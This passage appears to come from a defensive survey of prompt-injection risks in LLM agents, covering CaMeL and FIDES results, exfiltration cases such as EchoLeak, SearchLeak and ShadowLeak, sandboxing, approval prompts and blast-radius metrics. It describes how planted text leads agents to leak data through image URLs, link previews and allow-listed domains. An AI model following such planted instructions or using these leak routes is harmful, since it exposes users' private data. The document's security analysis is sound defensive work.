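|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attack success | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
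| | Tasks completed | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack success | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Attack success | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

CaMeL's 36.1% is surprisingly high for a system whose planner never reads planted text. The policies in the rerun may have been too loose, or many of the attacks may have changed values inside permitted calls. Other results also suggest caution about reruns by a competing team. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, Li and colleagues measured more successful attacks against FIDES than against an undefended agent with all three models. Since FIDES is designed to add restrictions, this may reflect how they adapted it to the benchmark. In a comparison by Sharma and colleagues, who were not promoting a rival to CaMeL, CaMeL left few attacks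 possible but also completed many fewer tasks.

CaMeL also completed almost no tasks on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark. It completed 0% with two of the models and 3.75% with DeepSeek, while undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. Having to write its program before seeing any data could explain this result, but so could a poor adaptation of CaMeL to the benchmark.

Li and colleagues also tested PACE with parts of it switched off, using the Qwen model on a smaller set of cases. On the AgentDojo cases, the undefended agent completed 76.8% of tasks, and 37.4% of attacks against it succeeded.

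| Parts switched on | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing of values only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Comparison of effects with the request only | 0% | 64.6% |
| All parts | 0% | 67.2% |

Tracing alone blocked nearly everything, including legitimate work. Most of the useful protection came from comparing a call's effects with the request. This comparison is closer to Progent's task permissions than to CaMeL's tags.

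A small test on one model used an automated attacker that adjusted its text after each attempt. The attacker reached its goal in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. In all 30 cases, the goal was outside what the user's request allowed, so the test doesn't cover attacks that misuse a permitted call.

### False content, wrong policies and plans that depend on the data

**False content in permitted fields.** An attacker who can't choose the action may still control its content. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails, one of which tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent makes the right tool calls but delivers a worthless result. In the support assistant, a planted line could put a false statement in the summary of a complaint. The company could require trusted data for the whole message, but then the assistant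 couldn't summarise complaints.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a quarantined model may have access to sensitive data while it drafts a reply. Planted text could make the model encode that data in invisible characters, which an employee reading the draft could miss. Confidentiality labels help because they apply to everything the model read, whether or not it is visible in the reply.

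**Wrong policies and labels.** The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and update security policies. Willison finds permission rules for cloud services hard to get right despite two decades of experience in application security, and he is nervous about asking ordinary users to write similar rules. Errors can also arise in the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python, whose loose handling of data types makes programs harder to check, and recommends a language designed for security.

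The systems also trust some inputs without checking them. FIDES, for example, trusts the user's messages and the tool descriptions. If an employee copies a paragraph from a customer's email into the chat box, any instructions hidden in it have the employee's authority. The chat box could label pasted text as untrusted, but only if it can detect that the text was pasted.

**Plans that depend on the data.** Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the planner needs to know. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

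| What the planner needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| It can pass data along without anyone reading it | 26 |
| A quarantined model must read the data, but the plan stays the same | 51 |
| The data determines which actions to take | 20 |

The last group is small in the workspace and travel environments but makes up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. A support desk has many such tasks, because the right response to a complaint depends on what the customer wants. The company could have the quarantined model pick from a fixed list of responses, such as "check delivery", "open a return" and "pass to an employee", so that an attacker could choose only among those.

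FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer confidential information from its choice of actions. Suppose the agent opens a debt advice page only for customers who owe money. The page's owner can tell that a customer is in debt, even though the agent sent no personal data. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would forbid almost any externally visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

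### Limits on writing untrusted text to memory

Two sessions that each seem to satisfy the Rule of Two can be unsafe if they share memory. Suppose the support assistant reads strangers' emails in one session and writes notes, with no access to customer records. In another, it reads the notes, opens customer records and sends email, but receives no outside content. An instruction in a stranger's email can be copied into the notes and reach the session that can leak the records. Dehghantanha also describes prompts that make an agent write them back into its memory, so that they survive from one session to the next.

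FIDES can prevent this because its labels stay on stored data. When a tool writes something, the stored value inherits the labels of the call and of everything the tool read. A note based on a customer's email would still be labeled untrusted months later, and the planner would see only a variable in place of the text. If the memory software drops the labels, the note looks like the company's own text when it is retrieved. A quarantined model's summary needs the same label as the original because it may repeat an instruction planted there.

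A stricter rule is to let the assistant save only what employees tell it. Adding a memory had raised the assistant's count from 20 source-action pairs to 30. This rule returns the count to 20, because memory is no longer an untrusted source and untrusted text can't trigger a write to it. However, the assistant would no longer save useful details from customers' messages. The company could allow a few fixed values, such as a preferred language chosen from a list, because they can't contain instructions.

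### Later systems and use in products

CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so it may detect a forbidden step only after completing much of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before any tool runs. Their system converts the program into a diagram of all its possible paths, and a separate program tests whether each path follows the rules. A company could require approval before any refund, for example. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. The method treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to a shell, the support assistant's most general tool.

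Some widely used products already have simpler versions of these ideas. Willison (2026) reports that the Claude chat assistant's tool for opening web pages accepted only certain addresses, including those that the user typed or a web search returned. This policy restricts where a value can come from, similar to a CaMeL policy on recipients. However, the tool also accepted links from pages it had opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. The policy allowed every address, and the order in which Claude opened the pages revealed the data. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

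OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, uses fixed rules to limit outgoing requests. This removes part of the trifecta, but planted text can still distort an answer. OpenAI intends it for people at higher risk because it also restricts useful functions.

The Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, which became the default in most paid plans in August 2026, relies instead on a model's judgment. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts across 72 attack scenarios against three Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation. A malicious package could present a data-stealing program as a normal step in running its tests, and Willison doubts that any version of Auto mode could prevent that.

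## Restricting outgoing data and isolating code

An attacker has to get data out of the system to steal it, so a company can prevent the theft by blocking the outgoing transfer, even if planted text has already manipulated the model and the model has read private records. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. A rule in ordinary code that blocks an image from loading or a connection from opening is deterministic.

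### Messages and tool calls

The most obvious way for data to leave the system is through a tool that sends it, such as the support assistant's mail sender. An attacker can use a tool that writes to a place outsiders can read just as well. Microsoft gives the example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories.

The usual control is a recipient allow-list, a list of permitted addresses that ordinary code checks before sending anything. Van hamme and colleagues recommend one for the OpenClaw agent that handles support email. It would stop the agent from following a planted instruction to send the customer list to an unknown mailbox.

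A list of approved recipients does not stop an attacker who is on it. The support assistant has to write to the customer who complained, and that customer may be the attacker, like Dana in the CaMeL example. The company therefore also has to limit which records the assistant can read while handling a complaint, or have an employee check the reply.

### Links, images and previews

Data can leave the system in the URL of an image that loads automatically, as in the flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. A link's URL can also carry data out, but only if an employee clicks the link.

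Some chat apps, such as Slack and Discord, fetch any link in a message without a click to show a title and a preview picture. PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw leaked data this way by default when people used it through Telegram. Willison (2024) reports in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that developers can switch previews off for the messages their app posts to Slack. They can easily overlook this route for data to leave, because the chat app makes the request and the agent's own network restrictions don't apply to it.

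Software can stop data from leaving this way by deleting external addresses from the model's output or removing the parts of them that could hold data. Google blocks external images entirely. Checkmarx, a security testing company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini's filter finds external image addresses and "will not render them". Such a filter has to recognise every way of writing a link and finish before the browser displays anything.

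Many assistants need to open web pages, so they can't block every outside address. In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company explains why it doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them. OpenAI checks the exact address instead:

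1. A separate crawler records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations.
2. When the agent wants to load an address, software looks for it in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it automatically. An address that the model has just made up from a customer's phone number is very unlikely to be there.
4. If it isn't there, the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to confirm.

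An attacker can still encode data in the choice and order of public pages, as Ayush Paul did with the alphabet links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would slow such a leak but not stop it. The article also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature.

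Output that an application blocks can still leak data when someone opens it in a log viewer. PromptArmor describes this risk in an application for checking customers' identities, which blocked a malicious image before the user saw it. If the log viewer loads images, a developer who opens the blocked reply to investigate it triggers the request that the application prevented. The log viewer is often a separate product, so the application's filter doesn't protect it. Showing log entries as plain text avoids the problem.

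### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Ravia (2025) announced the discovery by the research group Aim Labs in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public reports. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like normal business text but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search step put the email into the same context as internal documents. Microsoft's injection detector missed the instructions, and Copilot's answer included an image whose address contained internal data.

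Microsoft had two controls on this outgoing path. One removed outside links from answers but didn't recognise every link format. The other let the browser load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted that approved server, which passed the data on to the attacker.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context. Reddy and Gujral did not test these changes. *Compositional Threat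 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

Copilot had a similar flaw a year later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. After the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, Copilot's answer made the browser request an image through a different approved Microsoft service, which again contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft had a filter that made such images harmless, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too. Repairing one approved service evidently did not protect the others, so a company has to check what every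 domain on its approved list can do.

Since July 2026, Microsoft has also offered a preview of a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation, including messages that arrived before they switched it on (Office 365 for IT Pros, *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, 2026). Microsoft plans a general release in late January 2027. The setting would suit a finance director's mailbox better than that of a support desk, which mainly handles email from outside the organisation.

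### Approved domains

Companies often restrict the whole machine with a network allow-list, which lets programs connect only to named domains. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports how one failed in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's servers to function, so its list included them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The software that enforced the list allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

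Anthropic concluded that an allow-list entry is a "capability grant" because it gives the agent every function available through that domain. The company added a proxy, which relays and inspects traffic, and accepts a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the session token issued to that copy of Cowork. This blocks uploads to someone else's account on the same domain.

A list of allowed domains can also restrict the type of request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that developers using Codex, its coding assistant, can choose which domains and request methods to allow. A developer could allow downloads from a documentation site but block uploads. A download request can still carry data in its URL, so this restriction helps only if an attacker can't read the site's request logs.

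These lists don't help if the request starts on the vendor's machines. In the ShadowLeak attack, a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research, a web research agent, collect personal data from a Gmail inbox and open a web address containing that data. The request left from OpenAI's servers, and The Record quotes the researchers as saying this made the attack "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. The attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests before OpenAI fixed the flaw. A company that uses a hosted assistant therefore depends on the vendor to restrict and log these outgoing requests.

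### What runs inside a sandbox and what runs outside

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. A container is a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of the host's operating system (the kernel). A virtual machine has its own kernel and provides stronger separation, but takes longer to start.

Developers usually put the shell and any code the model writes inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the sandbox lets commands read files, write only within the project folder and make no network connections by default. Other parts of a system often run outside:

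- the program that sends the context to the model and receives its output
- tools for email and chat
- MCP servers
- the browser or app that displays the reply

In the OpenClaw case, a container without network access stopped the shell from sending data out. The messaging tool ran outside the container, so customer records could still leave by email or in an image URL, and Van hamme and colleagues' risk score stayed the same.

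The division can also change after a product's release. Cowork at first ran the entire agent in a virtual machine. Whenever that machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the program that calls the model outside it. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with databases on the user's computer. It considers the first move a minimal security loss, since code the agent runs is still inside the virtual machine. The MCP servers, however, now have whatever access the user's computer gives ordinary software, and administrators have to decide which servers to permit.

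A sandbox is particularly useful when an employee delivers the attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Such an attack is hard for a detector to catch because the instruction comes from the user. A sandbox still prevents the theft if it blocks outside connections or access to the credentials file.

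Sandboxes fail too, so developers need to test the boundary instead of assuming that it holds. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of container weaknesses, including configuration mistakes and kernel flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved so much of the benchmark that it no longer measures the model's limits. In Anthropic's own products, the established isolation software held up well, but the custom proxy failed. Symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, can also defeat a boundary. A link in a permitted folder can lead to a forbidden one unless the software follows the link before checking the path.

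The order of events also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has answered.

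Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also hide attacks from defenders. Cowork's virtual machine prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic's substitute is event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, which don't provide live monitoring.

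### Human approval

A company can require a person to approve an action that no technical rule can safely permit or forbid. The Rule of Two, for example, allows an agent to have all three of the risky properties it lists if a person supervises the agent. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft calls checking risky actions with the user "the last line of defense".

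Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's report on containment, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic says people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. In its usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

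A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably legitimate. If 97% were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. A better test would mix harmful requests with normal ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse. Anthropic says its auto mode, in which a model decides instead of the user, matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and by its own figures auto mode stops only about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

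The most practical remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. When an agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, OpenAI shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. In other cases, OpenAI blocks the request and has the agent try another approach.

The support assistant could likewise look up records and run isolated code without approval, but it would need an employee's approval to send an email, issue a refund or change an address. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the actual tool call and show the full recipient address and the values that will change. If the model wrote a summary for the employee to approve, planted text could influence the summary as well as the tool call.

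Approval also works only if the person understands the request. Anthropic relied on approvals in Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read shell commands. It chose a fixed boundary for Cowork because office workers can't reasonably judge whether a command is safe.

### Vendor settings that disable exits

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for business plans in February 2026. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the product's help page, describes its effect on each feature.

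| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in replies | May not appear, and ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |
| Apps in personal and small business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
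| Apps in centrally managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |

Reading only stored pages closes an exit, because opening one sends no request to the attacker's server, but web pages remain an untrusted source.

In managed company workspaces, apps are the largest remaining opening because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn them off. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any action in an app they don't trust, or write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result, such as a comment on a public page. It considers read actions less likely to send data out, but notes that they can supply the data an attacker wants to steal. OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

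Microsoft's comparable setting for Copilot, also in preview, makes Copilot answer without searching the web if an employee's prompt contains a credit card number or another type of sensitive data. Microsoft warns that the check covers only typed text, so it doesn't detect a card number in an uploaded file.

The company that runs the support assistant could combine several of these controls. The table starts with the original assistant, which has four untrusted sources and five consequential actions, and each later row adds one change.

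| Change | Source-action pairs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | |
| Block outside images in replies | 16 | Leaks when a reply appears on screen |
| Read web pages only from stored copies | 12 | Leaks through requested addresses |
| Run the shell in a container without network access | 12 | Leaks through shell commands |
| Require approval for emails and database changes | 12 | Actions that an attentive employee refuses |

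Running code in a container doesn't lower the count, because planted text can still make the assistant run code. But if the container holds only a read-only copy of the delivery logs, that code can do little more than waste computing time or give the employee a false result. Requiring approval doesn't lower the count either, because planted text can still make the assistant propose an email or a refund. The company could report that 8 of the 12 pairs now need an employee's consent, which distinguishes a control that depends on the employee's attention from connections the company has removed.

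## Counting entry points, paths and reachable resources

Structural metrics measure a system's attack surface from its design, without attacking the system. They range from a count of tools to an estimate of how much one compromised component can reach.

Suppose the company redesigns the support assistant. It removes the shell and all web access, makes the database account read-only and blocks outside images in replies. It keeps the mail tool, but ordinary code now fills in the recipient, so email can go only to the customer who opened the ticket.

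### Tools, sources and pairs

The original assistant has seven tools: a mail reader, a document search, a database lookup, a web page fetcher, a database update, a mail sender and a shell. The redesign keeps four of them. The remaining untrusted sources are customer email, the document store and the free-text database fields, and the only remaining consequential action is sending email. The number of source-action pairs therefore falls from 4 × 5 = 20 to 3 × 1 = 3.

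A pair count gives a shell command the same importance as an image request. A damage-weighted sum corrects this by giving each action a score w for the harm it could do:

damage-weighted sum = Σ w(action)

Suppose the company scores the shell at 5, database writes and email at 4 each, and URL fetching and outside images at 3 each. The scores sum to 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 19 for the original assistant and 4 for the redesigned one, regardless of the number of sources. If the company instead adds the scores over all pairs, the total falls from 4 × 19 = 76 to 3 × 4 = 12.

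These calculations are easy with a complete list of sources, actions and connections, which software can help compile. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes a program that reads the code of MCP servers and works out which function runs when a model calls each tool. The program then traces data from the model's request to sensitive operations, and from files or outside services to the tool's output. It analyses each tool separately because several tools often share code.

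An inventory of individual tools also misses attacks that combine several of them. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and reported 27,123 possible security flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. Analysts validated only the reports from a sample of servers, so most of the reports rest on automated checks alone.

### Privilege-escalation distance

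Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring how many steps separate an attacker's text from a privileged action. They draw the system as a graph in which each node is a stage of processing and each arrow shows that one stage can influence the next. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

privilege-escalation distance = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

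In the redesigned assistant, the shortest path takes three steps, from the customer's email to the context, to the model and to the mail tool. The original assistant also has a distance of 3, because all its actions, including the shell and the database update, are one step from the model. The redesign removed four of the five actions, but the distance stays the same as long as one path of that length remains.

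Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that a greater distance indicates more barriers to escalation. That is true only if the added steps can stop an attack. Suppose the company requires an employee to approve each email. The distance rises to 4, and the employee can refuse a suspicious message. If the company instead adds a second model that summarises each email before the assistant reads it, the distance also rises to 4, but the summary may repeat the planted instruction.

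The result also depends on the graph's level of detail. Drawing the context and the model as one node would reduce the distance from 3 to 2 without any change to the software, so a company should compare only graphs with the same level of detail. Dehghantanha and Homayoun normally give every step a weight of 1. A company could give the approval step a higher weight than the summary, but it would have to justify the difference.

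### What a malicious customer can still get

A fixed recipient has the same weakness as a list of approved recipients, because the attacker may be the customer who opened the ticket. Dana can hide an instruction that tells the model to include other customers' names and addresses in its answer. If the model follows it, the mail tool sends that data to Dana, as the design permits.

The document store creates a similar problem. It contains internal files, such as the rules for detecting refund fraud, and Dana can ask for those too.

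The company can close this path by limiting what the assistant can read in two ways. The program around the model adds the customer number from the open ticket to every database query, and the model cannot change it. The document search returns only articles the company would be willing to publish. The assistant then can't read anything Dana shouldn't see.

The pair count stays at 3, assuming some articles include tips sent in by customers. If staff wrote every article, the document store would no longer be an untrusted source and the count would fall to 2. Even then, the count wouldn't reflect the limit on database queries, which protects the most data. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 40,000 customers.

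| Measure | Original | Redesigned | With limits on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Untrusted sources | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Consequential actions | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Source-action pairs | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Damage-weighted sum | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Privilege-escalation distance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Customers whose records one attack can expose | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 |

The three remaining pairs still allow attacks. An attacker could submit a tip with a link to a fake payment page, and the assistant might pass the link on to other customers. Dana could also get the assistant to promise a refund in writing. Neither attack needs confidential data, so limits on reading can't prevent them.

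### Blast radius

The last row of the table is a simple form of blast radius, which is everything an attacker could reach or damage after taking over one component. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts only what the attacker can reach before the next authorisation decision. It discusses an incident in which a company lost both its production database and the backup. The same identity could reach both, so deleting the backup took no extra permission.

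Three papers from the summer of 2026 turn this idea into a calculation, but they measure different things.

**A bounded set of resources.** Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, considers agents that delegate work to other agents. Software outside the models gives each agent a list of permitted resources and a damage budget. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. For the agent at position i in the chain,

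BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − spent(i)}

R(i) is the set of resources the agent may use, ceiling(i) is its budget limit, and spent(i) is the amount used so far along the chain. The agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and enough budget left. Muruaga calculates the score from the number of people or systems affected (reach), how hard the damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is, with default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

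| Resource | Reach | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outside address | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose the main agent may use all five resources and has a ceiling of 1.0. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each handover, so a sub-agent gets 0.7. If the main agent has already used 0.40 on the team document, that amount also counts against the sub-agent's ceiling, leaving it 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The sub-agent can then reach only the calendar entry. The main agent has 0.6 left, which is enough for the calendar entry or the team document.

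Muruaga proves that the blast radius never grows along the chain:

BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1)

At each handover, the software intersects the previous agent's permissions with those of the new agent's role, so R(i) can't contain anything that R(i − 1) lacks. The remaining budget can't grow either, because the ceiling never rises and inherited spending never falls. A smaller budget admits only resources that the larger one also admitted. Both parts of the definition can therefore only shrink or stay the same. If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, the damage stays within that sub-agent's permissions and budget.

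The theorem assumes that the attacker can't compromise the software that checks permissions, that the scores are the same for every agent and that each agent inherits all earlier spending. It doesn't guarantee that the radius is small or even that it shrinks, because the lower ceiling removes a resource only when the remaining budget falls below that resource's score. The theorem shows only that the support assistant can reach no more than the employee who uses it, and that employee may open all 40,000 customers' records.

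The definition also applies to each resource separately. An agent with 0.5 left has both the calendar entry and the team document in its set, although using both would take 0.54. The set therefore lists what the agent could reach next and can overstate what the agent could reach in total.

Muruaga's system also forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending email outside the company. The support assistant does this whenever it answers a customer about an order. The company could exempt the combination, but that would also allow Dana's theft, so the company would still need to limit lookups to one customer.

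**Distance across the organisation.** Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, measures how far an agent's authority stretches across a company. The company forms a tree, with the whole organisation at the root, divisions and teams below it, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. For two actions, a and b, on different resources,

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the root as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. If both actions use the same resource, the distance is 0.

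In Parisel's example, one action writes wire transfers in Finance and another reads a release manifest in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, which is at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22. For two equally sensitive resources within one Finance team, at depth 3, the distance is only 1.75 × 1/128 ≈ 0.014.

An agent's blast radius is the largest distance between any two actions it can take, either directly or through agents it can influence. An agent influences another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and the distance between their actions reaches a threshold set by the company. In the example, one agent writes to an interest rate feed and a queue, both in Finance, and has a radius of 0.055 by itself. A second agent reads that queue and a signing key in Engineering. Including the second agent's actions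 raises the first agent's radius to 0.22.

The company has to supply an accurate tree, sensitivity labels, a list of each agent's actions and the thresholds. Parisel leaves the calibration of the thresholds and the accuracy of the resulting warnings to future work. Parisel also points out that the distance between reading a resource and destroying it is 0, because both actions use the same resource. Making the support assistant's database account read-only would therefore not change the distance between its database actions.

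Parisel's measure also barely reflects the size of a leak. If each customer's record were a separate resource inside a database at depth 4, two records would be at most 2 × 1/512 ≈ 0.004 apart. The measure suits a company worried about one agent linking Finance to Engineering, but a support desk worried about its customer list needs a different measure.

**Share of components.** Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, estimate how much of a system a false memory could affect before an agent stores it:

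attack radius = (the target and every component it can affect) ÷ (all components)

In a random network of 20 components, a component that affects no others scores 1/20 = 0.05. The most connected one affects 11 others and scores 12/20 = 0.60.

This calculation requires a complete map of which component depends on which, and it assumes the map doesn't change. The search stops after three links, so damage further along a chain isn't counted. Each component adds the same amount to the radius, whether it is a payroll system or a lunch menu, although MemSentry's risk score accounts for each component's importance elsewhere.

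The table compares how the three forms respond when the support assistant's lookups become limited to one customer.

| Form | What it produces | Response to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | A set of resources | Shrinks if each customer's record is a separate resource |
| Parisel | The largest distance between two actions | Changes little or not at all |
| Roy and Basu | A share of components | Doesn't change if the database is one component |

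A company that wants to measure how well it protects customer data should therefore also report how many records an attack can reach, as in the earlier table.

*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) estimates the probability that an attacker who starts at one machine reaches each of the others, then averages over all starting points. The starting machine always counts as compromised. Suppose a network has two machines, and an attacker on A has a 50% chance of reaching B but can't go from B to A. The four probabilities are 1 (A to A), 0.5 (A to B), 0 (B to A) and 1 (B to B), so the average is 62.5%. In an LLM-integrated system, such probabilities would mix susceptibility to attack with exposure.

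### How a better count can hide a greater risk

Howard warned that developers could lower the Windows score by routing several functions through one counted feature, and they could lower a tool count the same way. Suppose the redesigned assistant gains two narrow tools, one that moves a delivery to another day and one that issues a voucher worth up to 5 euros. The company gives each a damage score of 1. Including email, the assistant now has 3 actions, 9 pairs and a damage-weighted sum of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

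A developer then replaces all three tools with one that runs scripts on the company's internal services. If the company scores this tool at 5, the same as the shell, the number of pairs falls from 9 to 3 and the sum falls from 6 to 5. Both metrics improve, but the system is more dangerous because a script could email anyone or issue a voucher of any value.

Developers have good reasons to merge tools in this way. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested a design called code mode, in which an agent sees only two tools, one to search a catalogue of 42 tools and one to run scripts that can call any of them. Code mode cut the text that the models processed by 70% to 90%, and two of the three models also completed significantly more tasks. Rai notes that an earlier study by Felendler and colleagues found similar savings but a larger attack surface. A company should therefore count the functions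 that a script can call, which here means 42 instead of 2.

Damage scores need a similar rule. A tool that can do everything several other tools can do should score at least the sum of their scores. If a shell command in the original assistant can also send email (4) and fetch URLs (3), the shell should score at least 7 rather than 5.

The choice of weights can also change how risks rank. With Muruaga's default weights, sending an outside email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. If a company that handles medical data raises the weight for sensitivity to 0.4 and lowers the other two to 0.3, the record scores 0.79 and the email 0.71. Muruaga requires only that a resource at least as bad as another on all three factors must score at least as high. Either order satisfies this rule because the record is more sensitive, while an email is harder to undo and reaches more people.

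*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* gives a more explicit reason for its weights. It counts a high-risk tool as 4 and a medium-risk tool as 1, so that its software never chooses one irreversible action over two reversible ones. Two people labelled the tools, and the higher label was used when they disagreed. The rule about irreversible actions explains the order of the weights, but it doesn't show that deleting a file does four times as much harm as moving it. For a similar score that decides when a person must approve an action, Muruaga suggests asking experts to rank actions or using records of past incidents. A company could set its damage scores the same way.

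Wrong labels can undermine even a sound metric. In one of Muruaga's tests, a benchmark mislabeled two data-stealing tools as ordinary writing tools, so the rule against reading data and then sending it out did not apply to them, and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through.

### Comparisons with simulated attacks

No study appears to compare pair counts, privilege-escalation distance or the three forms of blast radius with real compromises. Roy and Basu describe a simulation for checking predicted blast radius against observed effects, but they report results only for how well MemSentry classifies memory writes as safe or dangerous.

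*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* comes closest to checking this. It counts the risky tools visible at each step, compares several ways of choosing which of 100 tools to show an agent, and runs 240 simulated attacks against each. The table gives per-step averages for the two tool measures.

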